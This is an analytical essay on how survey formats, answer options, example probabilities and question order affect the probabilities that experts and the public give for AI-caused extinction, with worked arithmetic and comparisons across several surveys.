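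Part of the difference could come from the way AI Impacts turned buttons into numbers. A button stands for a range, and in calculating how far people moved, AI Impacts replaced each range with roughly its geometric mean. For the 5–25% button this is

$$\sqrt{5 \times 25} \approx 11.2,$$

while the ordinary midpoint is 15. Someone who would have typed 20% presses the 5–25% button and goes into the data as 11%. Someone who would have typed 6% also becomes 11%, so the errors partly cancel out, but the method gives lower values than midpoints would. If AI Impacts treated the first estimates in the same way, some of the apparent effect of the buttons is arithmetic. Across all three forms the first estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, and it may be no coincidence that the median matches the converted value of a single button.

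AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and warns that it did no careful analysis or error checking. The poll is reasonable evidence that the answer format affects responses to this question, and that people give lower answers when offered buttons for small probabilities, but it is poor evidence of how much lower. It also can't show which format comes closest to what people believe. The buttons may have led people to give lower answers than they believed, or they may have given people with very low estimates an easy way to express them.

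### Two surveys of AI risk specialists

Two surveys in 2021 asked similar questions of people who work on the long-term risks of AI, but only one gave them a list of answers to choose from. In May, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked about 117 people to supply their own probabilities and received 44 replies. In the survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 75 respondents picked the value closest to their estimate from a list of 33 between 0.0001% and 100%.

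| Survey | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | The future is drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger | The same outcome because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |

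Bensinger thought the list of values might explain part of the gap. Fourteen of the values are below 10% and only two are above 90%, which he took as a signal that low answers are more normal. The low values also came first, so a respondent could start at 0.0001% and work up, but he doubted the order mattered much.

The research on television viewing suggests a slightly different prediction. If respondents take the middle of a list as typical, their answers should move towards the middle value, which here is 20% (the 17th of 33). Someone who believes 50% should then give a lower answer, and someone who believes 3% should give a higher one. This effect could still have lowered the median for specialists who would otherwise have said 30%, but it would not explain why the median fell as far as 10%. Bensinger's explanation concerns how finely the list divides the low end, and it could be right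 even if nobody took the middle value as a guide.

The surveys differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett counted catastrophes from the misuse of AI, which Bensinger's question about unintended behaviour leaves out, so their figure should have been higher than his if all else were equal. But Bensinger's wording, "drastically less" valuable, may cover more outcomes than "existential catastrophe" does. Bensinger would count the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential, whereas other specialists reserve the term for the loss of most of it.

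The samples also differed. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. MIRI staff were far more pessimistic than other respondents, with a median of 70% for unintended behaviour. Without them and the people who gave no affiliation, Bensinger's mean falls to 28%, not far from the other survey's 23%, but his median is still 26%. Only about 22 people remain, so chance could account for much of the difference. One of the people who ran the other survey attributed the gap to chance, the different definitions and Bensinger's own position, since respondents knew that he considered the risk high and some had followed an online discussion in which he said so.

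### Spreading probability over the boxes

ESPAI's five-outcome question divides the future into categories for respondents, though it has no ranges to tick. These categories can affect answers through *partition dependence*, a bias towards giving each category the same probability. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found this bias when people assigned probabilities to a set of events that covered every possibility. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know, which is the anchoring-and-adjustment account with an anchor set by the number of categories.

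Categories can affect people's answers even when the question doesn't list them. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of earlier work by Fox and Rottenstreich, illustrates this with the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. One wording leads people to think of two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, which suggests a probability of 1/2. Another leads them to compare Sunday with each of the other six days, which suggests 1/7. Asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't remove the effect. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the lower and upper probabilities people gave also depended on the number of categories.

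We can write the tendency as a formula. Let $b$ be the probability that a person would give if the categories had no influence, $K$ the number of categories and $w$ the weight on equal shares. The reported probability is then

$$r = \frac{w}{K} + (1 - w)b.$$

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind, which adds the support a person sees for an event to a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. The model has the same form as the earlier one for an anchored estimate, with $1/K$ in place of the anchor.

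The table uses a weight of 0.2 as an illustration, because nobody has measured the weight for questions about AI catastrophe.

| Underlying belief | Reported with 2 categories | Reported with 5 | Reported with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| 20% | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 42% |

People who think an extremely bad outcome is very unlikely are affected the most. A researcher who believes the chance is 1% reports almost five times that in the five-outcome question and almost eleven times that in a yes-or-no question. One who believes it is 20% reports her belief accurately in the five-outcome question, because an equal split across five outcomes also gives 20%.

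Dividing a category also raises its total. Suppose a survey replaced "extremely bad" with two boxes covering the same events, one for human extinction and one for other extremely bad outcomes. With six boxes, the researcher with a 1% belief would put a total of 7.5% into the two bad ones, up from 4.8%. A survey designer could therefore raise the figure for catastrophe by dividing bad outcomes into more boxes, or lower it by dividing good ones, without changing any definition.

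People with relevant knowledge may be less influenced by the answer options on offer. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, studied how people divide money among beneficiaries and choose from menus. The grouping of the options had less influence on people who had more experience distinguishing between them or had stronger preferences. It is not obvious that knowing how to train a neural network gives people the relevant experience for dividing probability among five outcomes for humanity's future.

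### Signs of even spreading in ESPAI

Every ESPAI respondent gets the same five boxes, so we can look for partition dependence only indirectly. The 2023 median for "extremely bad" was 5%. If the typical researcher gave a weight of 0.2 to an even split across the boxes, she would report 5% with an underlying belief of only 1.25%. If she gave the even split no weight, her underlying belief would have to be 5%. We can't tell which is true from the median alone.

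The low answers limit how much weight respondents can have put on equal shares. Since $b$ can't be negative, anyone who gives equal shares a weight of 0.2 must report at least 4% when there are five boxes. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, so 42% gave less. People prefer round numbers, so few of that 42% probably wrote exactly 4%, and most must therefore have put a weight of less than 0.2 on equal shares. Those who wrote 0 can't have put any weight on them.

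A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues strengthens this point. It used the same five labels to question 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. By the same reasoning, at least half of those researchers had a weight of 0.1 or less. The ESPAI median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the same categories have produced both 2% and 5%. The number of categories can't explain that difference, but the choice of researchers, events in the intervening years or chance could.

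The direct extinction question offers another check. It has two natural categories, extinction happening or not happening, so partition dependence should lead to higher answers than in the five-outcome question. The 2023 means, 16.2% for the general variant and 9% for "extremely bad", fit this well. If beliefs and weights were the same for both questions, the average weight would be

$$\bar{w} = \frac{0.162 - 0.09}{1/2 - 1/5} = 0.24.$$

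But both medians were 5%, so at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. With two categories, a person who gives such an answer can have a weight of at most 0.1. For the average to reach 0.24, the others would need an average weight of at least 0.38. This isn't absurd, since some people with no idea may write close to 50% when they see a single box and close to 20% when they see five. The calculation also assumes that the two questions describe the same event, but the five-outcome question takes HLMI for granted and has a broader label. Both differences should raise its answers, so they make its lower mean harder to explain without some effect of the format.

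The zeros printed in the boxes of the 2022 form could discourage people from spreading their probability evenly, because a person may start from zero instead of from 20% for each outcome. She could then put most of her probability on the outcomes she finds likely and stop when the total reaches 100%, leaving "extremely bad" at or near 0. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave both extreme outcomes a probability above zero, so 36% left at least one at zero.

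### Three scenarios for 2030

A dispute in November 2025 raised the same issue about a question on AI progress rather than catastrophe. The question came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of experts. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled "slow progress", "moderate progress" and "rapid progress", and asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. On average, they expected 28% to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress.

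In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow (2025) objected that the lowest option, the slow scenario, already described a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The survey had no option for stagnation or for "none of these". Yarrow argued that experts could take such a list as a guide to what is reasonable to expect, as Schwarz and Hippler think people do with a scale.

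A co-author of the LEAP report replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so an expert who expected even less progress could choose the slow one. The co-author also said that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that a longer list would burden respondents more. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that if the experts had seen the slow scenario as an absurdly high minimum, they should have given it much more than the modest share they did. He agreed, though, that an option for progress below all three scenarios might have been better.

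The "best matching" wording gave every expert a valid answer, but the options could still have influenced which one they chose. People who ticked "up to 2½ hours" on the high television scale also had a valid answer, and the scale still changed what the group reported. Yarrow was right that the distribution of answers to a single version can't show whether this happened. A large share for slow progress would have suggested that experts were not misled by the framing, and Tereick took a small share as a sign that they did not object to it. The result fits several explanations. An even spread would give each scenario 33%, and a preference for the middle option would push moderate progress above that, but experts who simply expected moderate progress would also have answered this way.

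The dispute did lead to a correction on a separate point. The institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, but reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. An expert would write 30% whether they were certain that 30% of the panel would choose slow progress or thought this only slightly more likely than not. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to describe the figures as expected shares.

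### Naming a threat or picking one from a list

Some surveys ask for the most likely causes of human extinction instead of a number. They can use an open question, where people write whatever comes to mind, or a list. Schwarz and Hippler compare answering an open question to recalling something from memory, and using a list to recognising it, which is easier. People are generally less likely to volunteer an opinion than to tick it on a list. They also rarely report an opinion that the list leaves out, even if there is a space for "other". The 2023 ESPAI survey fits this pattern. It asked 1,345 researchers how concerned they were about eleven AI scenarios, and only 115 added one of their own.

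In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. After weighting the answers to represent the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. The Existential Risk Observatory had found similar figures with an open question, about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. But when the pollster YouGov gave people a list in 2023 and let them pick up to three threats, about 17% picked "AI/robots".

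The two British figures come from different years and different samples, and the number of answers per person also differed. Nearly everyone in the open survey gave three, while the YouGov percentages suggest that most people picked two. Dividing by these numbers gives a rough share of all the answers that each threat received:

| Threat | Named in open question | Picked from list | Share of open answers | Share of list picks |
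|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 19% | 19% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% | 14% | 28% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% | 12% | 15% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| AI | 9% | 17% | 3% | 9% |

After this adjustment, climate change is an equally common answer in both formats, while AI is almost three times as common on the list. Nuclear weapons are also more common on the list, partly because Rethink Priorities separately counted people who wrote only "war". Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons why a list might lead more people to choose AI. They may not think of AI until they see it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but worry that it sounds silly, until the list shows them that it is an acceptable answer. The second reason is close to Young's explanation for the low estimates with buttons, although there the options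 made it easier to express less concern about AI.

Neither format measures how probable people think a catastrophe is. Someone can name AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction while giving it a one-in-a-million chance, or give it a 10% chance but leave it out because they think three other causes are more likely. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey asked Americans directly for the probability of extinction from AI before 2100. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. Everyone in that survey had to consider AI, including the many people who would never have brought it up themselves.

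## Do example probabilities in the question change the answer?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of college graduates for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It later asked again, this time listing the odds of some other events, such as being killed by lightning. The median was then 1 in 30 million.

### The public survey in the forecasting tournament

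The survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various threats and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). There were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*).

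Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the public survey in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute wanted ordinary people as a comparison group, so it recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The XPT report puts the sample at 912 college graduates. They answered the same extinction questions as the forecasters. Their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger's first thought was that the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

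The institute then went back to the same people with a different form of the question. It showed them ten events with their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X so that there was a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The institute asked about extinction from any cause and extinction from AI in both surveys, so there are two pairs of figures:

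| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, first survey | Public, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second median is 750,000 times lower than the first for extinction from any cause, and 600,000 times lower for extinction from AI. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270. A government weighing the cost of AI regulation against the lives it might save would reach very different conclusions from the two figures.

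A median can fall by a factor of 600,000 even if almost half of the respondents don't change their answers, so the medians don't show that the typical respondent divided her answer by that much. For example, if 49 of 100 people first answer 1% and the other 51 answer 2%, the median is 2%. If the 49 and two of the others answer 1 in 30 million in the second survey, the median falls to 1 in 30 million, even if the remaining 49 repeat their old answer. At least half of the real respondents must have given extremely low answers the second time, but the others may have changed theirs much less.

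Respondents seem to have lowered both answers together. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first survey and half in the second. The comparison is rough, because the two medians may come from different people. But the result resembles that of the German survey on government spending, where the anchors changed the amounts much more than the ranking.

Karger also describes a later survey in which the institute removed the lowest odds from the list. Several people then gave the lowest remaining number. He thinks they may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they mean "less likely than anything on your list", the number they write depends mainly on where the list stops. They might answer around 1 in 1,000 if the list ended there, or around 1 in a billion if it went that low.

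### Three changes at once

The second survey had a new answer format and a list of examples, and its respondents had already answered the question once. All three differences applied to everyone, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The "1 in X" format could lower answers even without examples. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a 5% chance of something less risky than the equivalent statement that it will happen to 1 in 20 people. A respondent who thinks the danger is slight may therefore answer 5% in one format but 1 in 200 in the other, because 1 in 20 sounds alarming to her. This would explain why the format lowers answers, but it gives no reason to expect a drop as large as the one in the survey.

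In an online discussion of the result, a critic offered a reason for a larger drop. People usually see percentages for events that could easily go either way, such as a party winning an election, and odds for events like winning the lottery. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds. Odds also make tiny probabilities easier to write. Few people would guess 0.0000033%, which is 1 in 30 million written as a percentage.

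Another participant in the discussion expected the examples to matter more than the format, and offered a small bet on it. The lightning and presidency examples give people specific low numbers to start from, and someone with only a vague view of the risk may not adjust far from them. People may also learn from the examples. Karger thinks people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and someone who learns how rare a 1-in-300,000 event is could reasonably decide that their earlier answer of 2% was a mistake.

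Asking the same people twice complicates things further. If a respondent answers 2% and the researchers then show her a list of very unlikely events before asking again, she may suspect that they thought her first answer was too high. People can take the same kind of hint from an anchor in ordinary conversation. A new group of respondents would have had no first answer to correct.

### Separating the format from the examples

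One participant in the discussion proposed an experiment that would swap the pairings. One group would see rare events with their chances in percentages, so that death by lightning becomes 0.0003% and the newborn's chance of becoming president becomes 0.00001%. The other group would see odds, but for much more common events:

- a coin landing tails (1 in 2)
- a die landing on five (1 in 6)
- two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9)
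- a random American adult identifying as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender (1 in 14)
- dying in a car accident at some point in one's life (1 in 100)

The table shows how this would fit with the two surveys the institute ran.

| Examples | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| None | First survey: 2% | – |
| Rare events | Proposed | Second survey: 1 in 30 million |
| Common events | – | Proposed |

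If the format caused the whole drop, the proposed group with percentages should answer around 2% and the group with odds around 1 in 30 million. If the examples caused it, the results should be roughly the other way round.

The results would be harder to interpret if both mattered. Let $f$ be the number of factors of ten by which the "1 in X" format lowers the median, and $r$ the number by which the rare examples lower it. If the two effects add up on a logarithmic scale, and asking the same people twice makes no difference, then

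$$f + r = \log_{10} 600{,}000 \approx 5.8.$$

In the proposed group with percentages and rare events, the median would fall by $r$. In the group with odds and common events, it would fall by $f - c$, where $c$ is the number of factors of ten by which common examples raise the median. Suppose the format and the rare examples each lower the median by 2.9 factors of ten, and the common examples raise it by 1. The median would then fall by 2.9 in the first group and by only 1.9 in the second, so the examples would seem to have a larger effect than the format even though the two effects are equal. Adding a third group that answers in the "1 in X" format without examples could solve this, because its median would fall by $f$ alone.

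An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the team had thought a lot about framing effects when it designed the tournament but hadn't spent much time on this one. The size of the drop surprised them all. The employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's forecasters, because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

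The critic accepted this, but pointed out that the effect on superforecasters and experts could be much smaller than the effect on the public and still be enormous. If the new form divided the superforecasters' answers by 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, their median probabilities of extinction from AI would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. Both groups would then think extinction from AI about as likely as a given person dying from lightning. When Rodriguez and Harris published their interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the new form on either group.

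The institute planned more research on small probabilities. Morris describes a proposal to test whether skilled forecasters can judge them consistently, and whether their judgments are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. One method under consideration was to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value, such as the risk of a lightning strike. Standard anchoring experiments begin with the same kind of question, so the comparison could shift the estimates it is meant to improve.

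Karger suggests testing question formats on risks with known rates, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. In 2024 Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind. Karger said that some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers, but that the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people and did not know whether the result would hold up.

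For extinction itself, we can at least check whether a low answer fits with a person's other beliefs. Suppose a respondent believes there is a 1% chance that the experts' figure of 3% is the right one to use. Even if the risk is zero in every other case, her answer should be at least

$$0.01 \times 0.03 = 0.0003,$$

or about 1 in 3,300. To answer 1 in 30 million consistently, she would have to put the chance that the experts are right at no more than about 1 in 900,000. Few people have grounds for that much confidence about anything so uncertain. This is a good reason to doubt the second set of answers, but it doesn't support the first set either, since 0.05% would pass the same test as easily as 2%.

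### The experts' 5% as an argument for concern

An example value can also appear in an argument that people read before they answer. One of the eleven arguments in AI Impacts' poll of the American public appealed to expert opinion. According to a reader who commented on the results, it included the claim that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%) on human extinction".

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates, behind even a control argument claiming only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts found this interesting because people constantly use expert opinion in public to justify concern about extinction.

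The reader suggested that the 5% acted as an anchor. The median first estimate in the poll was 11%, so at least half of the participants started well above the 5% that was meant to worry them. The reader also doubted that participants believed their first estimates, arguing that the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

Even a weak pull towards 5% could have this effect. If people give the experts' figure a weight $w$, a person's estimate $m$ changes by

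$$w(5 - m)$$

percentage points. The mean first estimate was 24%, so the average change is $-19w$. The other arguments, leaving out the one about music, raised estimates by about 1.3 points on average. A weight of only 0.07 would be enough to cancel a rise of that size. This could happen if everyone moved slightly towards 5%, or if one person in fourteen adopted the experts' figure and the rest ignored it.

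The experts' figure is real information, so moving towards 5% would not necessarily be a bias. The word "substantial" in the argument suggests that 5% is worrying, but respondents who started at 24% can learn from the figure that people who know more about AI are less worried than they are.

The ranking of the arguments is also fragile. The main round had 500 people and eleven arguments, so about 45 people read each argument. Across the round, 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, or about nine and seven people per argument. One argument had to come last, and a few people answering differently could change which one.

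A better test would randomly assign people to versions of the same argument that mention no figure, 5% or 30%. If the reader is right, the 5% version should do worse than the version with no figure, and the 30% version should do better. The researchers could also show another group the same 5% but say that a computer had picked it at random. The figure should still affect that group's answers if the cause is anchoring, but not if people were learning from the experts.

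AI Impacts has made the poll's data public, so anyone can try a rougher test. If the 5% figure anchored people's answers, those who started below it should have moved up after reading about the experts, and those who started above it should have moved down. Some of this will happen after any argument, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a less extreme one the next time. The pattern would suggest anchoring only if it were stronger for the expert argument than for the other ten.

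### Does a researcher's "5%" mean 5%?

AI researchers also answer in percentages in ESPAI, so their median might be different if they answered in another format. Rounding alone can't explain a median of 5%, because, as AI Impacts points out, very small probabilities would round to 0% or 1%.

A critic suggests instead that researchers start with the belief that extinction from AI is "extremely unlikely but not impossible" and look for a percentage that sounds right, rather than rounding a tiny number they already have in mind. Most percentages people come across are between 1% and 99%, and the rest of the questionnaire probably asks for percentages in that range too, so 5% seems like a very low answer. If the researchers had been thinking in odds, 1 in 20 would have seemed very high, and they might have said 1 in a million, which the critic thinks is closer to their actual opinion.

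Karger gives an example that fits this account. A *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. Many people who are worried about AI would give a lower number.

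However, some people do give fractions of a percent when asked for a percentage. Half of the superforecasters in the XPT gave 0.38% or less for extinction from AI. In the institute's later project with 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk, the sceptical group's estimate was 0.1%. These answers show that people who believe the chance is very small can express it as a percentage. They don't rule out the critic's explanation, though, because these people are more practised with probabilities than most AI researchers.

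Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI and wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ*, also points to the many answers of 10% or more. She argues that it would be strange if those researchers meant their answers but the ones who wrote 5% did not.

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5% in the five-outcome question, and 42% gave less. If about one in seven of that 58% (just over 8% of the whole sample) actually believed the probability was below 5%, the median belief would be below 5% too. The critic can therefore be right about the median even if most of the high answers are sincere.

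If only those 8% had overstated their belief, though, the median would fall just to the highest of the answers below 5%, perhaps 4% or 3%. In the December 2024 answers that Hanania cites, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or below. For the true median to be 1% or less, up to another quarter would have to believe 1% or less despite writing a higher number. For it to be 1 in a million, half of all the researchers would have to believe the probability is 1 in a million or less.

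Grace thinks many of the answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but says this doesn't affect the median. She is right as long as the people who gave higher numbers meant them. If enough of them didn't, the median would fall among the lowest answers, and it would matter a lot whether people who answered 1% meant 1% or 1 in a million.

The mean is much harder to bring down. In the 2023 five-outcome question, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. The 20% who gave at least 5% but less than 10% contributed at most 2 points to the mean, and the 42% who gave less than 5% contributed at most 2.1. If everyone in these two groups had meant zero, the mean would still be about 5%. Anyone who thinks researchers see a negligible risk on average must therefore explain the answers of 10% and above, which is where Grace's argument is strongest.

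These calculations cover only people who overstate their belief. If equally many researchers wrote 3% but meant 10%, the errors would roughly cancel and the median would stay the same. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the research plans that Morris describes, expects errors with very small probabilities to be mostly overstatements. He thinks people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, because they so rarely think about such improbable events. This seems plausible for chances of one in a million, but it is less clear that it applies to someone deciding between 3% and 10%.

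Grace also argues that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI have probably already come across examples of rare events. If such examples lead people to lower their estimates and stick with the lower numbers, these researchers should have lowered theirs already. But those who report having given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought give similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest.

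This counts only moderately against the critic. People who find the risk alarming have more reason to think about it, so the group that has thought most may include many who gave high estimates from the start. Anyone who follows the debate will also have seen many estimates in percentages, and people can think about AI for years without comparing its risk with that of lightning. The critic adds that people who have publicly given a percentage may find it hard to change it later.

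Grace also notes that she knows of only one observation of the effect in the XPT's public survey, and that even if the effect is common, the lower answers might not be more reliable. The most direct way to find out whether the effect applies to AI researchers would be to give a random half of the next ESPAI sample a "1 in X" box with no examples. The critic's explanation would be hard to defend if their median were near 1 in 20, but if it were 1 in 10,000, we could learn little from the earlier surveys' percentages about how large a risk researchers believe they face.

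## Do earlier questions about AI's benefits or particular dangers change the answer?

An earlier question can influence a later answer even if neither contains a number. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) studied this in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*. They asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life as a whole, and varied the order and wording. They then compared the correlation between the two answers, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, give these results:

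| Version | Correlation between marriage and life |
|---|---|
| Life first, then marriage | 0.32 |
| Marriage first, then life | 0.67 |
| Marriage, job and leisure first, then life | 0.43 |
| Marriage first, then life, with a joint introduction | 0.18 |
| Marriage first, then life apart from what had already come up | 0.20 |

Answers about life and marriage shared 10% of their variation (the squared correlation) when people answered about life first and 45% when they answered about marriage first. People who had just thought about their marriage used it to judge their life, an effect called assimilation. Questions about work and leisure weakened the effect because they gave people other things to consider.

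The joint introduction told people that the next two questions were about their happiness with marriage and with life in general, which made them treat the questions as a pair. People try not to repeat themselves in conversation, so respondents seem to have taken "life in general" to mean the rest of their life. The last row supports this explanation, because asking explicitly about the rest of life led to almost the same correlation. There was also a contrast effect, in which unhappily married people reported higher life satisfaction when the introduction led them to leave out their marriage, and happily married people reported lower satisfaction.

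The averages could hide both effects. If thinking about marriage makes happily married people more satisfied with life and unhappily married people less satisfied, the average may stay the same while many individual answers change. The direction can also differ between groups. Schwarz and Bless describe a study by Haberstroh and colleagues in which students rated their academic and life satisfaction. Asking about academic satisfaction first raised the correlation between the two ratings from 0.53 to 0.78 among German students, but lowered it from 0.50 to 0.36 among Chinese students. Haberstroh and colleagues think the Chinese students were more alert to the risk of repeating themselves.

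These results are unusually clear-cut. According to the psychology blog Replication Index, which cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi, earlier questions have only a small effect on life satisfaction answers, and the pattern varies between studies. The marriage experiment is therefore better evidence that an earlier question can work in either direction than that the effect is usually large.

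### What decides the direction

Schwarz and Bless (1991), in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, proposed the *inclusion/exclusion model* to explain when each effect occurs. To judge whether something is good or bad, a person needs a mental picture of it and a standard to compare it with. Her judgment moves towards what she has just thought about if that becomes part of the picture, and away from it if it becomes part of the standard.

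In one experiment, thinking about a politician involved in a scandal lowered Germans' trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in every other individual politician they rated. The disgraced politician belongs to the group, so he made it look worse. When people rated another individual, they compared that separate person with him, which made the other politician look more honest.

Schwarz and Bless think three checks decide how people use a thought:

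1. **Why did it come to mind?** People disregard a thought if they believe something irrelevant put it in their head. They rarely suspect this in a survey, because the thoughts feel like their own and they assume that neighbouring questions are related.
2. **Is it about the thing I am judging?** If so, it goes into the picture. If not, it may become the standard.
3. **Would I be repeating myself?** If so, people leave it out, as they did after the joint introduction.

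The second check can depend on a few words in the instructions. First-year students who recalled a good event from the last two years became more satisfied with their present life, and those who recalled a bad one became less satisfied. The effect reversed when the instructions added that these were the years before they came to university. The events were equally recent, but the added words placed them in an earlier period of the students' lives.

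Questions about AI can create the same kind of boundary. A survey might ask about chatbots and then about "future advanced AI systems". Respondents who see these as one technology may judge future systems by their experience with chatbots, while those who see them as different may compare the two and find future systems more alarming because chatbots seem harmless.

The model also predicts that a single earlier question could have opposite effects on two variants of the direct extinction question. If people first rate the danger of terrorists using AI to engineer a virus, their answers to the general variant should rise, because such a virus is one way AI could cause extinction. But the scenario doesn't involve humans losing control over AI, so it might make that danger look remote by comparison and lower answers to the variant about loss of control. Nobody seems to have designed a survey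 to test this prediction, and the model may not apply to probabilities, since Schwarz and Bless developed it for judgments of good and bad.

### A risk question after one about medicine

Suppose a survey asks how much AI will improve medicine and then whether AI will do more good or harm overall. We can represent the answer to the second question as the average of the considerations that come to mind, each scored from −10 to +10. If the survey skips the medical question, a respondent thinks of job losses (−4), fraud (−6) and better medicine (+4), so her average is −2.

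The medical question can make her overall judgment more or less favourable. If it makes her count medicine twice, her average rises to −0.5. If she leaves medicine out because she has already given her opinion on it, only job losses and fraud remain, and her average falls to −5.

More generally, let $J$ be the average of $n$ considerations and $b$ the score of the one the earlier question asks about. Counting it twice changes the average by

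$$\frac{b - J}{n + 1},$$

while leaving it out changes the average by

$$-\frac{b - J}{n - 1}.$$

The changes are +1.5 and −3 with three considerations, but would be only +0.6 and −0.75 with nine considerations and the same average. People who have many considerations in mind should therefore be harder to influence. Schwarz and Bless cite an election study by Simmons, Bickart and Lynch that fits this prediction. In that study, earlier questions influenced political judgments less as the election drew nearer. Schwarz and Bless suggest that voters had more relevant information in mind by then.

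People have to weigh AI's medical benefits when they judge its overall effect, but not when they estimate the probability of extinction. A person can consistently expect AI to cure many diseases and still see a 5% chance that it wipes out humanity. An earlier question about medicine should therefore matter mainly to people who judge the danger by how they feel about AI as a whole. It would lower their estimates if it made them feel better about AI, and raise them if they set medicine aside and thought only about AI's other effects.

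Both reactions could happen in the same survey. If half of the respondents lowered their answer from 6% to 3% and the other half raised it from 6% to 9%, the mean would still be 6%. A researcher who compared only the means would miss the effect of question order, which would show up in the spread of the answers.

Wording that connects the two questions should also matter. An introduction such as "We will now ask about the benefits and the risks of AI" resembles the joint introduction in the marriage experiment and might encourage people to keep benefits out of their answer about risks. Putting the medical question on a separate page among questions about health should make people more likely to carry their favourable view over to that answer.

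### The researchers who rated eleven dangers first

The 2023 round of ESPAI can be used to test whether earlier questions about dangers change the answer. Before the five-outcome question, Grace and colleagues had a random half of the respondents, 1,345 people, rate how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The other respondents reached the five-outcome question without rating the scenarios.

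AI Impacts describes the scenarios as "everyday risks", and most of them are. Among respondents who rated the scenarios, the share who thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern was 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 71% for worsening inequality. But the list also included dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses (73%), and a powerful AI system whose badly set goals lead to a catastrophe. Half of the sample had therefore considered a catastrophe caused by AI before they saw the word "extinction".

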